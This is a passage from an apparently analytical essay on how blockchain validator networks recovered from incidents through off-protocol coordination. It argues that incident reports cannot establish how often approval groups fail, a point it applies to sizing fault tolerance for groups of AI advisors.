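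Except after the brief loss of finality in May 2023, recovery depended on people communicating outside the protocol. This worked, but it brought back the problems that consensus protocols are meant to solve. Operators on Holesky received opposite instructions about slashing protection a day apart, and anyone who read only the first would have acted against the plan. They also had to trust whoever named the correct chain. Cosmos Hub's validators similarly depended on Cosmos Labs. Three weeks earlier, Figment had paused its Injective validators at the request of that network's foundation. An attacker who could imitate such a request might be able to stop a network without controlling any validators.

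Incident reports show how certain failures happen, but not how often approval groups fail. Nobody writes a report when 14 signers outvote a faulty one, or when a shared error goes unnoticed. A designer therefore can't use these cases to estimate the probability of failure when choosing f for a group of AI advisors.

Even a detailed investigation may not show how many members were faulty. The federation's signatures are public, but CertiK notes that nobody has published which software version each signer was running. CertiK also couldn't identify the final transaction that must have loaded the false result into the signers' machines just before the theft. Without the signers' logs, outsiders can't tell whether all 15 had the same flaw or a few rejected the tokens and were outvoted.
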